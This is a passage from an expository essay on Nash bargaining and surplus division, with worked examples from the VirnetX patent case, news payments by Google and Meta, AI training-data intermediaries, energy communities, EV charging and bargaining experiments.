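- **The survey.** He inferred from a customer survey that 18% of sales of Apple's mobile devices would not have happened without FaceTime. VirnetX's share of the profit on those sales came to $606 million, or $5.13 per device.

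Both calculations counted only the additional profit from FaceTime, so Apple's disagreement payoff was implicitly what it would have earned without the feature. Weinstein started from an equal split and then gave Apple 55% and VirnetX 45%, because Apple would have had more bargaining power in 2009. The camera calculation implies a total profit of about $1.3 billion, so each percentage point of the split was worth about $13 million. He also calculated a royalty without Nash's solution, taking 1% of the price of the devices, which came to $708 million. The jury awarded $368 million.

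The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit threw out the award. Chief Judge Prost (2014), in *Virnetx, Inc. v. Cisco Systems, Inc*, found fault with both the jury instructions and Weinstein's testimony. She reasoned that Nash's theorem proves an equal split follows from certain premises, but an expert who relies on it has to show that those premises hold in the case. Weinstein had not shown this, and his move to 45% did not fix the problem because he explained it only by Apple's stronger position. Prost also worried that jurors would hesitate to move far from a 50% starting point, even if the evidence supported a very different split.

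The judge compared Nash's solution to an older rule of thumb that gave the patent holder 25% of a product's value, which her court had already rejected. She thought Nash's solution improved on that rule in one way, because it divides only the additional profit from the patented feature instead of the profit on the whole product.

The ruling is consistent with Nash's theory. An equal split of money follows from symmetry, and Weinstein said that the two sides were not in symmetrical positions. He could have defended 45% with evidence about how long each company could wait for a deal, or with comparable licences. The disagreement point also needed more attention. If Apple could have built video calling without VirnetX's patents and kept 80% of the extra profit, the surplus from a licence would have been only a fifth as large, and VirnetX's 45% would have fallen from $588 million to about $118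 million. The court didn't decide whether Weinstein had measured the profits correctly, because its objection to the split was enough.

Trial courts had previously disagreed about such testimony. In a dispute between Oracle and Google, a California court excluded a Nash calculation for "clothing a fifty-percent assumption" in mathematics. A New Jersey court accepted a 50–50 split because the expert had based it on the facts of the case. Law360's *A Guide To Understanding Fed. Circ.'s VirnetX Opinion* (2014) told patent holders not to panic, since the ruling left room for Nash's solution in principle, but warned that trial judges might demand more evidence. In a later appeal, the Federal Circuit's *Virnetx Inc. v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2019) affirmed the lower court's judgment without giving reasons, so it offers no guidance on weights. According to Larsen and Zhang, no standard method has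 replaced the equal split.

Internet radio royalties raise a different problem because a service needs licences from several record companies at once. In the United States, the Copyright Royalty Board sets the rates when the two sides don't agree, and economists have presented both Nash and Shapley models in its proceedings. In each negotiation, the disagreement point is what the service would earn without that company's recordings.

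If listeners would abandon a music service that lacked any one of three companies' catalogues, the service is like the car maker with three essential suppliers. Nash-in-Nash payments would again exceed the whole surplus, while the Shapley value would give the service and each company 25% of it. If listeners would barely notice a missing catalogue, both models leave most of the surplus with the service. Evidence about how listeners react to missing music can therefore matter more than the choice of weights.

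### What Google and Meta owe news publishers

*Paying for News* (Holder, Mateen and colleagues, 2023) estimates that Google and Meta would owe US publishers between $11.9 billion and $13.9 billion a year for news on Google Search and Facebook under the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, a bill that would let publishers bargain collectively. The paper estimates the advertising revenue that each platform earns from news and assigns half to the publishers.

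| | Facebook | Google Search |
|---|---|---|
| US advertising revenue | About $29 billion | About $60 billion |
| Share due to news | 13.2% | 35% |
| Revenue from news | $3.8 billion | About $21 billion |
| Publishers' payment at 50% | $1.9 billion | $10–12 billion |
| Publishers' payment at 40% | $1.5 billion | $8–9.5 billion |
| Publishers' payment at 30% | $1.2 billion | $6–7 billion |

The Facebook share comes from a survey of how much of people's time on the site is spent on news. The Google share comes from a Swiss study, which found that at least half of searches are for information and that 70% of the demand in those searches is for results from news media.

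Holder and colleagues defend the 50% with bargaining theory and evidence from older contracts. They searched a database of licences and kept six from 1997 to 2007, in which news providers received between 40% and 50% of revenue. The average was 46%, although some providers also received fixed payments. ABC, for example, got $7 million a year on top of half the net sales from its radio news.

This is more evidence than Weinstein gave for his split, but it isn't neutral about bargaining power. Holder and colleagues argue that Google's and Meta's deals pay publishers too little because the two companies have so much market power, so they treat the older contracts as the norm. The contracts don't show which market's balance of power is fair, so someone has to decide. Other analysts chose differently. The Swiss study gave publishers 40%, while the economist Hal Singer argued that in a competitive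 market they would get all the revenue from news.

The disagreement point is a larger weakness. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that any payment should subtract what publishers already gain from the platforms, such as readers who click through to their sites, but they lacked the data to estimate this benefit reliably for the US. The formula for two internet networks that share a connection applies here. If news is worth N to the platform, and the platform is worth T to the publishers, equal gains require a payment of (N − T)/2. With N at $3.8 billion and T at zero, Facebook owes $1.9 billion. If its referrals were worth $2 billion to publishers, it would owe $0.9 billion, and if they were worth more than $3.8 billion, the publishers would owe Facebook.

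N should also measure what Facebook would lose without news, which may be less than it earns from the time people spend reading news. If users would spend half of that time on other posts with just as many advertisements, N would be $1.9 billion and the payment would fall to $0.95 billion, even with no referrals. Holder and colleagues, however, argue that news is essential to the platform.

Even the share of activity due to news is uncertain. Holder and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which news made up 5.3% of interactions on Facebook, and they calculate that Facebook's own figures for time spent imply about 20%. With a 50% split, the payment would be about $0.8 billion at the lower share and $2.9 billion at the higher. By comparison, changing the publishers' weight from 50% to 30% only reduces the payment from $1.9 billion to $1.2 billion.

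In a 2024 follow-up article for Poynter, Holder and colleagues reported wide interest in their method, along with questions and criticism. Their estimates are far above what the platforms have paid. The New York Times was to get around $100 million from Google over three years, and publishers in Australia have received about US$150 million a year since a 2021 law pushed the platforms to negotiate. If talks fail there, the government can require arbitration in which both sides submit final offers. Holder and colleagues consider arbitration important because it keeps rich companies from wearing down small publishers by prolonging the talks. In Rubinstein's model, that would reduce the bargaining weight a platform gets from being more patient.

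Canada passed a similar law in June 2023, and Meta responded by blocking Canadian news on Facebook. Perhaps the news was worth less to Meta than it expected to pay, in which case there was no surplus to split, or it may have given up a profitable deal to discourage other governments from passing such laws. This affects any estimate of a fair payment, because N is small under the first explanation, while the second would leave the estimates of N unchanged.

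## Dividing the participants' share and paying it out

A rule that awards news publishers half of a platform's revenue from news doesn't determine what the journalists get, which is often nothing. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists 24 major deals in which AI companies bought data, and only seven of them pay the people who made it. Reddit's users and News Corp's journalists are among those not paid. In a longer list of 73 deals, *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) finds only six that mention a share of revenue for contributors. But journalists at *Le Monde* used their union to win a 25% share, and HarperCollins splits the money equally with its authors. Even so, if a newspaper won half the surplus from a deal and passed on a quarter of that, its journalists would get an eighth of the surplus.

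When payoffs are money and the participants bargain as one party, Nash's rule determines only their total share. Every way of dividing the four sellers' 50 gives the same Nash product. The participants therefore need another rule to divide their share, and a way to pay it out that doesn't discourage them from working.

### Equal, proportional or by contribution

Ahluwalia, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation*, simulate three plants that make liquid oxygen, nitrogen and argon for the same customers. If the plants schedule production together for a month, their total cost falls by 19.77%, mainly because work moves from plant 3, which pays the most for electricity, to plant 2, which has spare capacity. Plant 2's own cost doubles, so it would refuse without compensation. Each plant therefore receives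 a transfer of

(its cost under the joint schedule − its cost alone) + (total saving ÷ number of plants).

This is the per-participant Nash solution with the three plants as the parties, so each plant saves the same amount. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars, and a negative transfer is a payment.

| | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost alone | 171.4 | 111.3 | 339.8 |
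| Cost under the joint schedule | 158.2 | 225.3 | 116.0 |
| Transfer | +27.8 | +155.0 | −182.8 |
| Final cost | 130.4 | 70.3 | 298.8 |
| Saving with equal division | 41.0 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| Saving in proportion to cost alone | 33.9 | 22.0 | 67.2 |

Equal division cuts plant 2's bill by 37% and plant 3's by only 12%. Proportional division would cut every bill by 19.8%, but plant 2 would get the smallest amount despite taking on most of the extra work.

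Neither equal nor proportional division depends on what the plants could save in pairs. Suppose plants 2 and 3 could save 96 without plant 1, plants 1 and 3 could save 30, and plants 1 and 2 could save nothing. The Shapley value, which pays each plant the average of what it adds over every order in which the plants could join, then gives the three plants 14, 47 and 62. Plants 2 and 3 get 109 between them, more than the 96 they could save on their own, so they stay. Equal division gives them 82 and proportional division gives them 89, so under either rule they would do better to leave together. Ahluwalia and colleagues require only that no single plant does worse than it would alone.

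The Shapley value doesn't always prevent such departures either. *A Cooperative Game-Theoretic Framework for Real-Time Deviation Settlement in Local Energy Communities* (González-Rueda, Núñez Lugilde and colleagues, 2026) studies neighbours who trade electricity and don't always use the amount they planned. Suppose households pay the grid 13 cents for a unit and get 5 cents for a unit they sell to it. Each unit they trade with each other instead saves them 8 cents in total. If household A has one unit to spare and households B and C are each one unit short, the three can save 8 cents in total.

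| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, with a community price of 9 cents | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Nucleolus | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Under the proportional rule, A sells its unit for 9 cents, and B and C each buy half of it. But A and B could save 8 cents without C, and the proportional rule and the Shapley value give the pair only 6 and 6.7 cents, respectively. A group's complaint is what it could earn alone minus what it gets. The nucleolus makes the largest complaint of any group as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. González-Rueda and colleagues prove that all three rules leave every household at least as well off as it would be alone, but that only the nucleolus always removes the incentive for a group to leave.

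In this example, a stable division leaves B and C with nothing, as it did the two buyers who faced a single seller. Neighbours who want to keep everyone involved might reasonably choose a different division and accept the risk of a breakaway.

The rules also differ in how much calculation they require. The Shapley value and the nucleolus generally need a value for every possible group of households. The Amsterdam data that González-Rueda and colleagues use has ten households, which form 1,023 groups, and thirty households would form more than a billion. The proportional rule needs only each household's own deviation and the total. When all the households deviate in the same direction, no deviations offset each other, and all three rules give the same result.

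Paying by contribution can also encourage investment. In a simulation in *Fair Cost Allocation in Energy Communities* (2025), extra battery storage cuts the total cost for a group of communities from $195.48 to $163.73. The Shapley value gives $21.71 of the $31.75 saving to the community that added the storage. According to the paper, a rule that ignores where savings come from may weaken the incentive to buy batteries.

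Bargaining weights can also reward contribution. *Three-Phase Unbalance Mitigation via DSO-FRA Coordination* (2026) uses them this way for participants who help a grid operator balance its load, because equal weights would pay them all the same. A participant's weight rises with the help it gives and falls with its dependence on the cooperation. The first adjustment is easy to defend as fair. The second gives less to those who need the deal most. That may predict what strong bargainers would get, but it is hard to justify as a standard of fairness.

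In an auction, the members of a group may have to divide a price. *Coopetitive Ad Auctions* (Hoy, Jain and Wilkens, 2012) considers advertisements that benefit more than one company, such as one for a Samsung laptop that also benefits Microsoft. Suppose two companies value a click on a shared advertisement at 120 and 80, and the best rival advertisement is worth 99. Together they have to bid 99 to win, and any division that charges neither more than its own value is an equilibrium. Hoy and colleagues single out the egalitarian division, which makes the worse-off company as well off as possible. Here it charges them 69.5 and 29.5, so each gains 50.5. If they paid in proportion to their values, they would pay 59.4 and 39.6.

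How the companies pay also matters to the seller. In the general form of the second-price auction, each winner pays only what others lose because it takes part. The seller would collect 19 from the first company and nothing from the second, because the second company's value isn't needed to beat the rival.

### One bargain for many creators

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an intermediary that bargains for all the writers, artists and other creators whose work an AI firm buys for training. In the paper's model, each creator chooses how much effort to put in, at a cost that rises with the square of the effort. More effort makes the work more accurate, which makes the firm's AI more useful and raises the firm's revenue.

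Without the intermediary, the firm sets a price per unit of effort for each creator. To get more effort from a creator, it has to raise the price on every unit it buys from them, so it buys less effort than would be best for the two sides together. If the firm could take the work without paying, the creators in the model would produce nothing.

The intermediary and the firm choose the payments that maximise

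(sum of the creators' gains)^w × (the firm's gain)^(1 − w),

where w is the creators' bargaining weight and every gain is measured from what that party would get elsewhere. The payments have to meet three conditions. Each creator must find it worthwhile to put in the efficient amount of effort, nobody may end up worse off than they would be elsewhere, and the intermediary has to break even. Only the sum of the creators' gains enters the formula, so they count as one party, like sellers in an association.

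### Why a price per unit is not enough

Suppose there are four creators, each unit of effort adds 1 to the firm's revenue, and h units of effort cost a creator 0.01h². The last unit then costs 0.02h, so effort is efficient when h is 50. At that level, the four creators add 200 to revenue at a cost of 100, which leaves a surplus of 100. If the firm pays p per unit of effort, a creator stops when the next unit would cost p, at h = 50p. Effort is therefore efficient only if p is 1, and the firm then pays out all 200 of its revenue.

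| Payment | Creators' gain | Firm's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 per unit, the firm's choice | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.67 per unit | 44.4 | 44.4 | 88.9 |
| 0.75 per unit | 56.25 | 37.5 | 93.75 |
| 1 per unit | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 per unit, with 50 returned to the firm | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If the only payment is a price per unit, that price determines both how hard people work and how the money is split. Splitting the gains equally then wastes a ninth of the surplus. Nash's rule with equal weights would choose a price of 0.75, which wastes 6.25% of the surplus, the same fraction as when a platform posted one price to one buyer.

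Dai and colleagues separate the incentive for effort from the division of the surplus by using a two-part tariff, a price per unit plus a lump sum that doesn't depend on effort. The price stays at 1, so creators still choose 50 units. The lump sum moves money between the sides without changing anyone's behaviour. In the example, each creator earns 50 for effort and pays a fixed 12.5. The effort costs the creator 25, which leaves a gain of 12.5. A different bargaining weight would change only the lump sums.

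In general, the firm's lump sum equals its revenue minus the payments for effort, its agreed share of the surplus and its payoff elsewhere. Dai and colleagues describe this sum as a licence fee that the firm pays and the creators' lump sums as subsidies. Here the firm receives a lump sum and the creators pay theirs, because payments for effort alone would already give the creators everything. If the intermediary has running costs, a price of 1 with no lump sum would leave the firm with a loss.

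A fixed charge on creators can't depend on what they produce without affecting their incentives, so a creator who falls ill and delivers nothing would still owe 12.5. Dai and colleagues object to a version of the scheme in which the AI firm itself charges creators an upfront fee, partly because creators would distrust a buyer who asked them for money. An intermediary that deducted the charge from earnings would look less suspicious, but creators would still risk owing more than they earned.

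### Shares that follow contribution

The four creators were interchangeable, so each got the same share. Dai and colleagues focus mainly on creators who differ in originality. In their model, everyone's work contains some individual error and may contain a common bias, such as a fashion or a prejudice. Original creators have little of this bias. The others share it, so the more of their work the firm has, the less another piece adds.

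Suppose two original creators have none of the bias and six others share it fully. Each creator's cost for h units of effort is h²/128, and the strength of the bias is set so that the total surplus is again 100. The efficient effort is then 64 units for each original creator and 16 for each of the others. At that level, the last unit of effort from each of the others adds only 0.25 to revenue.

| Gain under each arrangement | Each original creator | Each of the six others | Firm | Total |
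|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm sets the prices | 8 | 1 | 59.8 | 81.6 |
| Efficient prices per unit, no lump sums | 32 | 2 | 24 | 100 |
| Two-part tariff, equal bargaining weights | 16 | 3 | 50 | 100 |

When the firm sets the prices, the original creators cut their effort by half, while the others cut theirs by only 30%. Dai and colleagues call this an originality penalty, though the firm still pays almost three times as much per unit for original work. The firm gains most by buying less of the work it would otherwise buy the most of.

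Dai and colleagues divide the creators' 50 using weights inspired by the Aumann–Shapley value. This version of the Shapley value raises everyone's effort together from zero to the efficient level, rather than adding people one at a time, and credits each person with what their own effort adds along the way.

An original creator's first unit adds 1 to the surplus, and the last adds nothing because its cost equals its value. The average is ½, so 64 units contribute 32. The other six creators' units also start near 1, but they lose value faster because the six duplicate one another. Their average is ⅜, so each of these creators contributes 16 × ⅜ = 6. The contributions add up to 2 × 32 + 6 × 6 = 100. With equal bargaining weights, each creator gains half of their contribution, which is 16 for an original creator and 3 for each of the others.

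To reach those gains, the intermediary deducts 16 from each original creator's pay and adds 1 to every other creator's. The lump sums in this case therefore favour the less original creators, although Dai and colleagues describe the scheme as a way of subsidising originality. The original creators still gain twice as much as when the firm sets the prices, because they receive the full value of their last unit of effort.

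An equal division would give each of the eight participants 6.25, so the two original creators would get 12.5 between them. They could get 32 by leaving and bargaining with the firm under the same weights. The contribution weights also give them 32, so in this example they have no reason to leave.

The creators' 50 also depends on the firm being unable to bypass the intermediary. If it could go back to buying from creators one by one when talks failed, the first row of the table would be the disagreement point, leaving only 18.4 to share, and the firm would end up with 69. Dai and colleagues leave open whether the law should require creators to join, and note that such collective bargaining would probably need an antitrust exemption.

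Dai and colleagues assume that the intermediary knows everyone's costs, originality and outside options, and that it can measure effort and base contracts on it. They suggest proxies such as automated tests of code, graded answers and verified credentials, and they present the design as a benchmark, not a finished policy. Originality is probably the hardest input to determine. There is no agreed way to measure a novel's share of a common bias, and as training becomes the main use of new work, there will be fewer ordinary sales from which to judge its value.

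Poor information also changes the best mix of payments. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) examines licences for music that AI companies train on, with a fixed fee and a royalty that depends on how much each song influenced the output. When a large rights holder bargains with the company, they set the royalty rate to limit the risk to both sides, then set the fixed fee to reach the agreed split. If estimates of a song's influence are unreliable, both sides prefer to rely more on the fixed fee. A larger fixed fee protects musicians from bad measurement but weakens the link between pay and contribution.

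Paying creators for training data can reduce sales of their own work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells two creators' work alongside images or text from an AI trained on it. If the platform doesn't pay for training, it has to preserve the weaker creator's sales, or she will leave and take her data with her. If it must share its AI revenue, her share is enough to keep her there. The platform then raises the price of the creators' work and moves customers to the AI, and the weaker creator sells nothing. Both creators are still better off and total surplus rises, but consumers are worse off.

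How the two creators divide the AI revenue doesn't affect the total that the platform pays. With the qualities in Luo and colleagues' example, 0.7 and 0.4, dividing the revenue by contribution to the AI's quality gives the creators 64% and 36%. But if the weaker creator's data is of little use to the AI, her share may not cover her costs, in which case she leaves. Dividing the revenue equally keeps her on the platform but gives the stronger creator less.

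### A charging hub and its users

Stolwijk, Fernández-Zapico and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Electric Vehicle Charging Strategies at Energy Hubs with Justice-informed Profit Distribution*, apply Nash's rule to a charging station with solar panels and a battery. Drivers who leave their cars plugged in for a few hours let the station charge the cars when electricity is cheap, and some also let it draw power back from them. The resulting saving is the surplus to be split. Without a deal, the station serves no cars and earns what it can from its battery and panels, while each driver charges immediately at another station, which adds a profit margin to its costs.

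The rule maximises

(operator's gain)^E × (user 1's gain)^e₁ × … × (user n's gain)^eₙ,

where each e is the energy that a user charges and E is the total for all users. The operator's exponent therefore equals the users' exponents combined. If payments can move money freely, every party's gain is in proportion to its exponent. The exponents add up to 2E, so the operator gets E/2E, or half, of the total gain. A user gets e/2E, which means that the users share the other half by energy charged.

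Suppose three users charge 5, 10 and 15 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and the total gain is €2.40. The operator gets €1.20, and the users get €0.20, €0.40 and €0.60, which is 4 cents per kWh. With equal exponents, all four parties would get €0.60. At the station that Stolwijk and colleagues simulate, which serves about 29 cars a day, equal exponents would leave the operator with roughly a thirtieth of the gain. Weighting by energy keeps the operator's share at half regardless of the number of users.

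The simulation combines charging records from a Californian campus with Dutch electricity prices for 2025, and averages the results over 24 days.

| | Average price per kWh | Operator's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | €0.348 | €6.94 |
| Nash's rule | €0.309 | €17.09 |
| Nash's rule with a price cap | €0.306 | €16.28 |

These averages are consistent with the equal split. The cars take about 260 kWh a day, so a price cut of 3.9 cents per kWh is worth about €10.10 a day to the users, and the operator's daily profit rises by €10.15.

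### What a price cap changes

Stolwijk and colleagues object to plain Nash bargaining because it treats all users alike, although some have less freedom than others to choose when they charge their vehicles. People on low incomes tend to have tighter schedules, and many drivers can't charge at home. Under the plain rule, these users tend to pay more because of constraints they can't control.

The higher prices come from the disagreement point. Everyone who only lets the station delay charging gets the same discount per kWh off the price they would have paid elsewhere at that hour. (Users who let the station draw on their batteries get a larger discount to cover the wear.) Suppose the three users above would have paid 42, 35 and 28 cents per kWh elsewhere because they arrive at different times of day. With a 4-cent discount, they pay 38, 31 and 24 cents. They all gain equally per kWh, and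 the 14-cent gap between the most expensive and cheapest hours remains.

Stolwijk and colleagues therefore add a cap on the price per kWh. The idea comes from sufficientarianism, the view that justice requires everyone to have enough rather than the same amount. They set the cap at €0.369, the 90th percentile of the prices that the plain rule produces. The cap removes some agreements from consideration, as group threats do in Vohra and Ray's solution, but it leaves everyone's weight and disagreement payoff unchanged.

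In the example, the cap lowers the first user's price from 38 to 36.9 cents, saving that user 5.5 cents on 5 kWh. The others bear this cost in proportion to their weights, so the operator loses 3 cents and the other two users each pay about 0.1 cents more per kWh. In the simulation, the operator's profit falls by 5%, the average price falls by 1%, and the users' share of the total gain rises from 50% to about 54%.

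A single price for everyone would remove the gap but drive away the users with the best alternatives. In the example, a flat price of 28.7 cents would raise the same money, but the user who takes half of the energy would leave because they can pay 28 cents elsewhere. A cap avoids this problem by lowering the highest prices without raising the others much.

The level of the cap is harder to defend. Sufficientarianism doesn't determine a price, and a percentile measures what other users pay, not what anyone can afford. If electricity prices doubled, the cap would rise with them. The cap also doesn't depend on income, so it helps a well-paid driver who arrives at an expensive hour but not a poor one who pays 36 cents. Stolwijk and colleagues recommend testing other thresholds and, in future work, basing the cap on household income, charging needs and flexibility.

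## Testing the split against misreporting and human judgement

The charging station could look up what its drivers would have paid elsewhere. Most platforms would have to ask participants what they could get elsewhere, and a participant who understands Nash's rule knows that claiming a better alternative brings a larger share.

### Overstating the no-deal payoff

Nash's rule gave the four sellers 65 of the 100 when they could earn 30 on a rival platform and the platform could earn nothing without them. If they falsely claim that they could earn 40, they get

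40 + ½ × (100 − 40) = 70.

The lie adds 10 to what the sellers keep before the split and removes 10 from the surplus, half of which they would have received. They gain 5 and the platform loses 5. The platform can also gain 5 by inventing costs of 10. The total then looks like 90, so the sellers get 60 instead of 65, and the platform keeps 40 instead of 35, including the 10 it claimed as costs.

The party with the lower bargaining weight gains more from lying. If the platform's weight is 0.75, the sellers gain 7.5 by overstating by 10, while the platform would gain only 2.5 from the same overstatement. If the platform and the sellers count as five equal parties, one seller who overstates by 10 gains 8, and the other four parties lose 2 each.

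If both sides overstate what they could earn alone by the same amount, the split doesn't change, but neither side has a reason to stop there. Suppose the platform claims it could earn 45 alone. The sellers' best reply is to claim 55, which leaves no apparent surplus and gives them 55. If they claimed more, a deal would look pointless and they would be left with their true 30. The platform's best reply to 55 is 45, so neither side wants to change its claim. The same is true of any two claims that add up to 100, as long as neither is below the true figure. Without checks, the sellers could therefore end up with anything from 30 to 100.

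Treating outside earnings as a floor only partly solves the problem, because above 50 an extra 10 in the claim brings the full 10.

The two sides may also honestly disagree about the costs of a breakdown. Crawford (1980), in *A Note on the Zeuthen-Harsanyi Theory of Bargaining*, examined an older argument for Nash's solution, in which the side less willing to risk a breakdown makes the next concession. The argument assumes that both sides see these costs in the same way. Crawford showed that its conclusions can be extremely sensitive to small departures from that assumption, depending on how optimistic the bargainers are.

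Records can settle some of these disputes.

| Claim | Records that could check it | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's costs are 10 higher | Invoices, payroll and audited accounts | Costs that the platform shares with its other businesses |
| The sellers could earn 30 on a rival platform | Payout statements from the rival, tax returns | Worse terms if all the sellers moved at once |
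| The platform could earn 10 from its own brand | Own-brand sales in places with no outside sellers | Customers who came for the other sellers |

Checking every claim is expensive, so a platform might check a sample and fine those who lie. If an auditor checks one claim in ten and only corrects the false ones, a participant who overstates by 10 still gains 4.5 on average. The fine has to exceed 45 to make lying unprofitable.

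In a truthful auction, bidders gain nothing by misstating their values, but the platform can still misstate its own. With one buyer whose value is uniform between 0 and 1, and an item that is worthless to the platform, the Nash price is 0.25 and average revenue is 0.1875. If the platform claims it could get 0.2 for the item elsewhere, the Nash price rises to 0.4 and average revenue to 0.24. If it claims one-third, the price rises to 0.5, the monopoly price. A regulator could test the claim by checking what the platform received for items that buyers had turned down.

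### Should cautious sellers get less?

When the sellers value an amount of money x at √x and the platform values it at x, the product (100 − s) × √s peaks where 100 − s = 2s. The sellers therefore get 33.3 of the 100, as before, and the platform gets 66.7.

This is plausible as a forecast, since people who are afraid of losing a deal accept worse terms. It is also somewhat defensible as a standard of fairness. The sellers value a certain 33.3 as much as a 58% chance of getting all 100, and the platform values a certain 66.7 as much as a 67% chance. By that measure the two sides are closer than they are in money, and a 50–50 split would favour the sellers, giving them the equivalent of a 71% chance and the platform 50%.

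The objection is that the sellers receive a fixed sum, not a gamble, and their attitude to risk matters only because Nash's utility scale is built from choices between gambles. That attitude may also reflect poverty. Suppose the sellers' utility is the square root of their total wealth, including savings. They get 33.3 with no savings, 41.8 with savings of 10, and 47.7 with savings of 100. The sellers' preferences are the same in all three cases, but the poorest get the least. A platform that wants to be fair has good reason to measure gains in money instead, which gives a 50–50 split.

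### Lying about preferences

A platform that did take risk aversion into account would have to rely on what the sellers told it. Suppose they report that they value an amount of money x at x^c, where c is between 0 and 1 and a lower c means more caution. Nash's rule then gives them 100 × c/(1 + c). This rises with c, so they do best to claim that c is 1 and that they care only about average income.

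Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, modelled misreporting as a game in which each side chooses the utility function it reports. When the two sides divide a single good and nobody may claim to enjoy risk, each does best to claim no risk aversion, whatever the other reports, so they divide the good equally. A platform that asks about risk therefore ends up with the same split as one that measures only gains in money. In this case misreporting removes the Nash solution's penalty for risk aversion, which was hard to justify.

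A deal may also cover several things, such as commission, search placement and access to customer data. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied two people who divide several goods and may report any increasing utility function that does not imply a love of risk. Under both Nash's rule and the KS rule, one equilibrium outcome is the division a market would produce if both people had the same income and spent it according to their true tastes.

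This is because both rules give each person at least half of the payoff they report for getting everything. If you report that you value each good at its market price, you are sure to receive at least half of the total market value. The other person can then get no more than the remaining half, so they can do no better than the bundle they would have bought with it.

Misreporting can greatly change how Jones and Smith divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, which they want for their vitamins. If both are honest, the KS rule gives Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith everything else, so each gets 800 milligrammes. The market division gives Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, so Jones gets 1,200 milligrammes and Smith gets 600. Nash's rule gives that division even when both are honest. Misreporting under the KS rule can therefore erase the difference between the two rules, although there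 may be other equilibria.

People do not always pick the most profitable report. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* describes an experiment in which bargainers persistently misstated their values in their bids to get a better price, and played strategies that were never better than an alternative. People may therefore misreport even under rules that make honesty the best strategy.

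### Equal money in the laboratory

Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, tested whether real bargainers respect Nash's axioms. They had 30 pairs of male students bargain face to face, with each pair doing one of three tasks. All ten pairs given the same task reached exactly the same agreement.

| Task | Nash's rule | KS rule | What all ten pairs chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide $1 | 50 and 50 cents | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
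| Divide $1, but the first player may get at most 60 cents | 50 and 50 | 37.5 and 62.5 | 50 and 50 |
| Divide 60 chips, worth 2 cents each to the first player and 1 cent to the second | 60 and 30 | 60 and 30 | 40 and 40 |

The second task imposed a cap like the regulator's cap on the platform, and it made no difference, as the independence axiom requires. The results of the third task contradict invariance to rescaling. Doubling the value of one player's chips should not affect how many chips each player gets, but the pairs gave the first player 20 chips instead of 30, which reduced their combined earnings by 10 cents.

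A habit of dividing the money equally explains all three results, so the second task is weak evidence for independence in particular. Nydegger and Owen acknowledged that their players knew each other's payoffs and could talk freely.

A defender of Nash could reply that cents are not utility. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf designed a 1979 experiment to meet that objection and describe it in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982). Pairs bargained by computer over 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize. If a player follows the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the utility of a share is the chance of winning, however cautious the player is. The size of the prize only changes the unit in which utility is measured, so Nash's rule predicts 50 tickets each.

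When one prize was $1.25 and the other $3.75, players who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost equally. When both players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 67 tickets on average, fewer than the 75 needed for equal expected winnings.

Roth and Malouf ran another experiment to test whether the invariance axiom holds for people who cannot compare their winnings, as the first result seemed to show. In some of the games, the first player could get up to 150 chips, and each chip for the second player reduced that maximum by two. If rescaling made no difference, the first player would get 75 chips and the second 37.5. Players who did not know what the other's chips were worth still tended to take about 50 each. People seem to equalise whatever both sides can see, whether that is money or chips.

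Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, separated the effects of what each player knew when one player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reports that the agreement depended mainly on whether the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes. Talks failed more often when the players were unsure what each other knew. If this carries over to platforms, sellers who learn how much the platform earns will press for more, and a platform that expects this has a reason to keep its profits private.

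Roth and Schoumaker also found that bargainers who had come to expect different shares later got different shares. A customary commission rate could persist in the same way, because each side expects the other to insist on it.

### A test with free-form bargaining

*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) tested the axioms on 210 people in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all students. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens by exchanging messages and offers, and players changed partners after each round. The hens laid eggs that the players sold for real money. The 12 tasks differed in how many eggs each player's hens laid, how much tax each player paid, and how many hens each would get without a deal.

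Pairs reached agreement 86% of the time, and 99% of the agreements distributed all the hens, as Pareto optimality requires. When the two players were in identical positions, 94 of 105 pairs split the hens equally, which is consistent with symmetry. A tax that applied only to earnings above the usual agreement had no significant effect, which supports independence. When the tax did reach the usual agreement, the taxed player earned less, as Kalai and Smorodinsky's monotonicity axiom implies.

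Invariance to rescaling failed again. When one player's hens laid twice as many eggs, the most common agreement gave that player 50 hens and the other 100, so both earned the same.

Navarro and Veszteg also found that people sometimes accept less than they would get without a deal. In one task, no deal would have paid one player 180 and the other 30, while an equal split would have paid each 100. More than half of the agreements gave the stronger player less than 180. But nobody agreed to an equal split when it would have paid the stronger player 62% less than no deal.

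The comparison below covers all the tasks. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some rules give the same answer in some tasks.

| Rule | Agreements that match it exactly | Average distance from the agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division of the money | 45.5% | 20.6 |
| Equal division, with the no-deal payoff as a floor | 43.0% | 11.7 |
| Nash | 27.7% | 17.3 |
| Equal gains | 24.4% | 15.2 |
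| KS | 12.7% | 17.3 |

Equal division was the most common agreement, but the floor rule came closest on average, as it had in the earlier experiment with an outside option. Navarro and Veszteg got similar results when they repeated the test on 84 people with plain tokens instead of hens and taxes.

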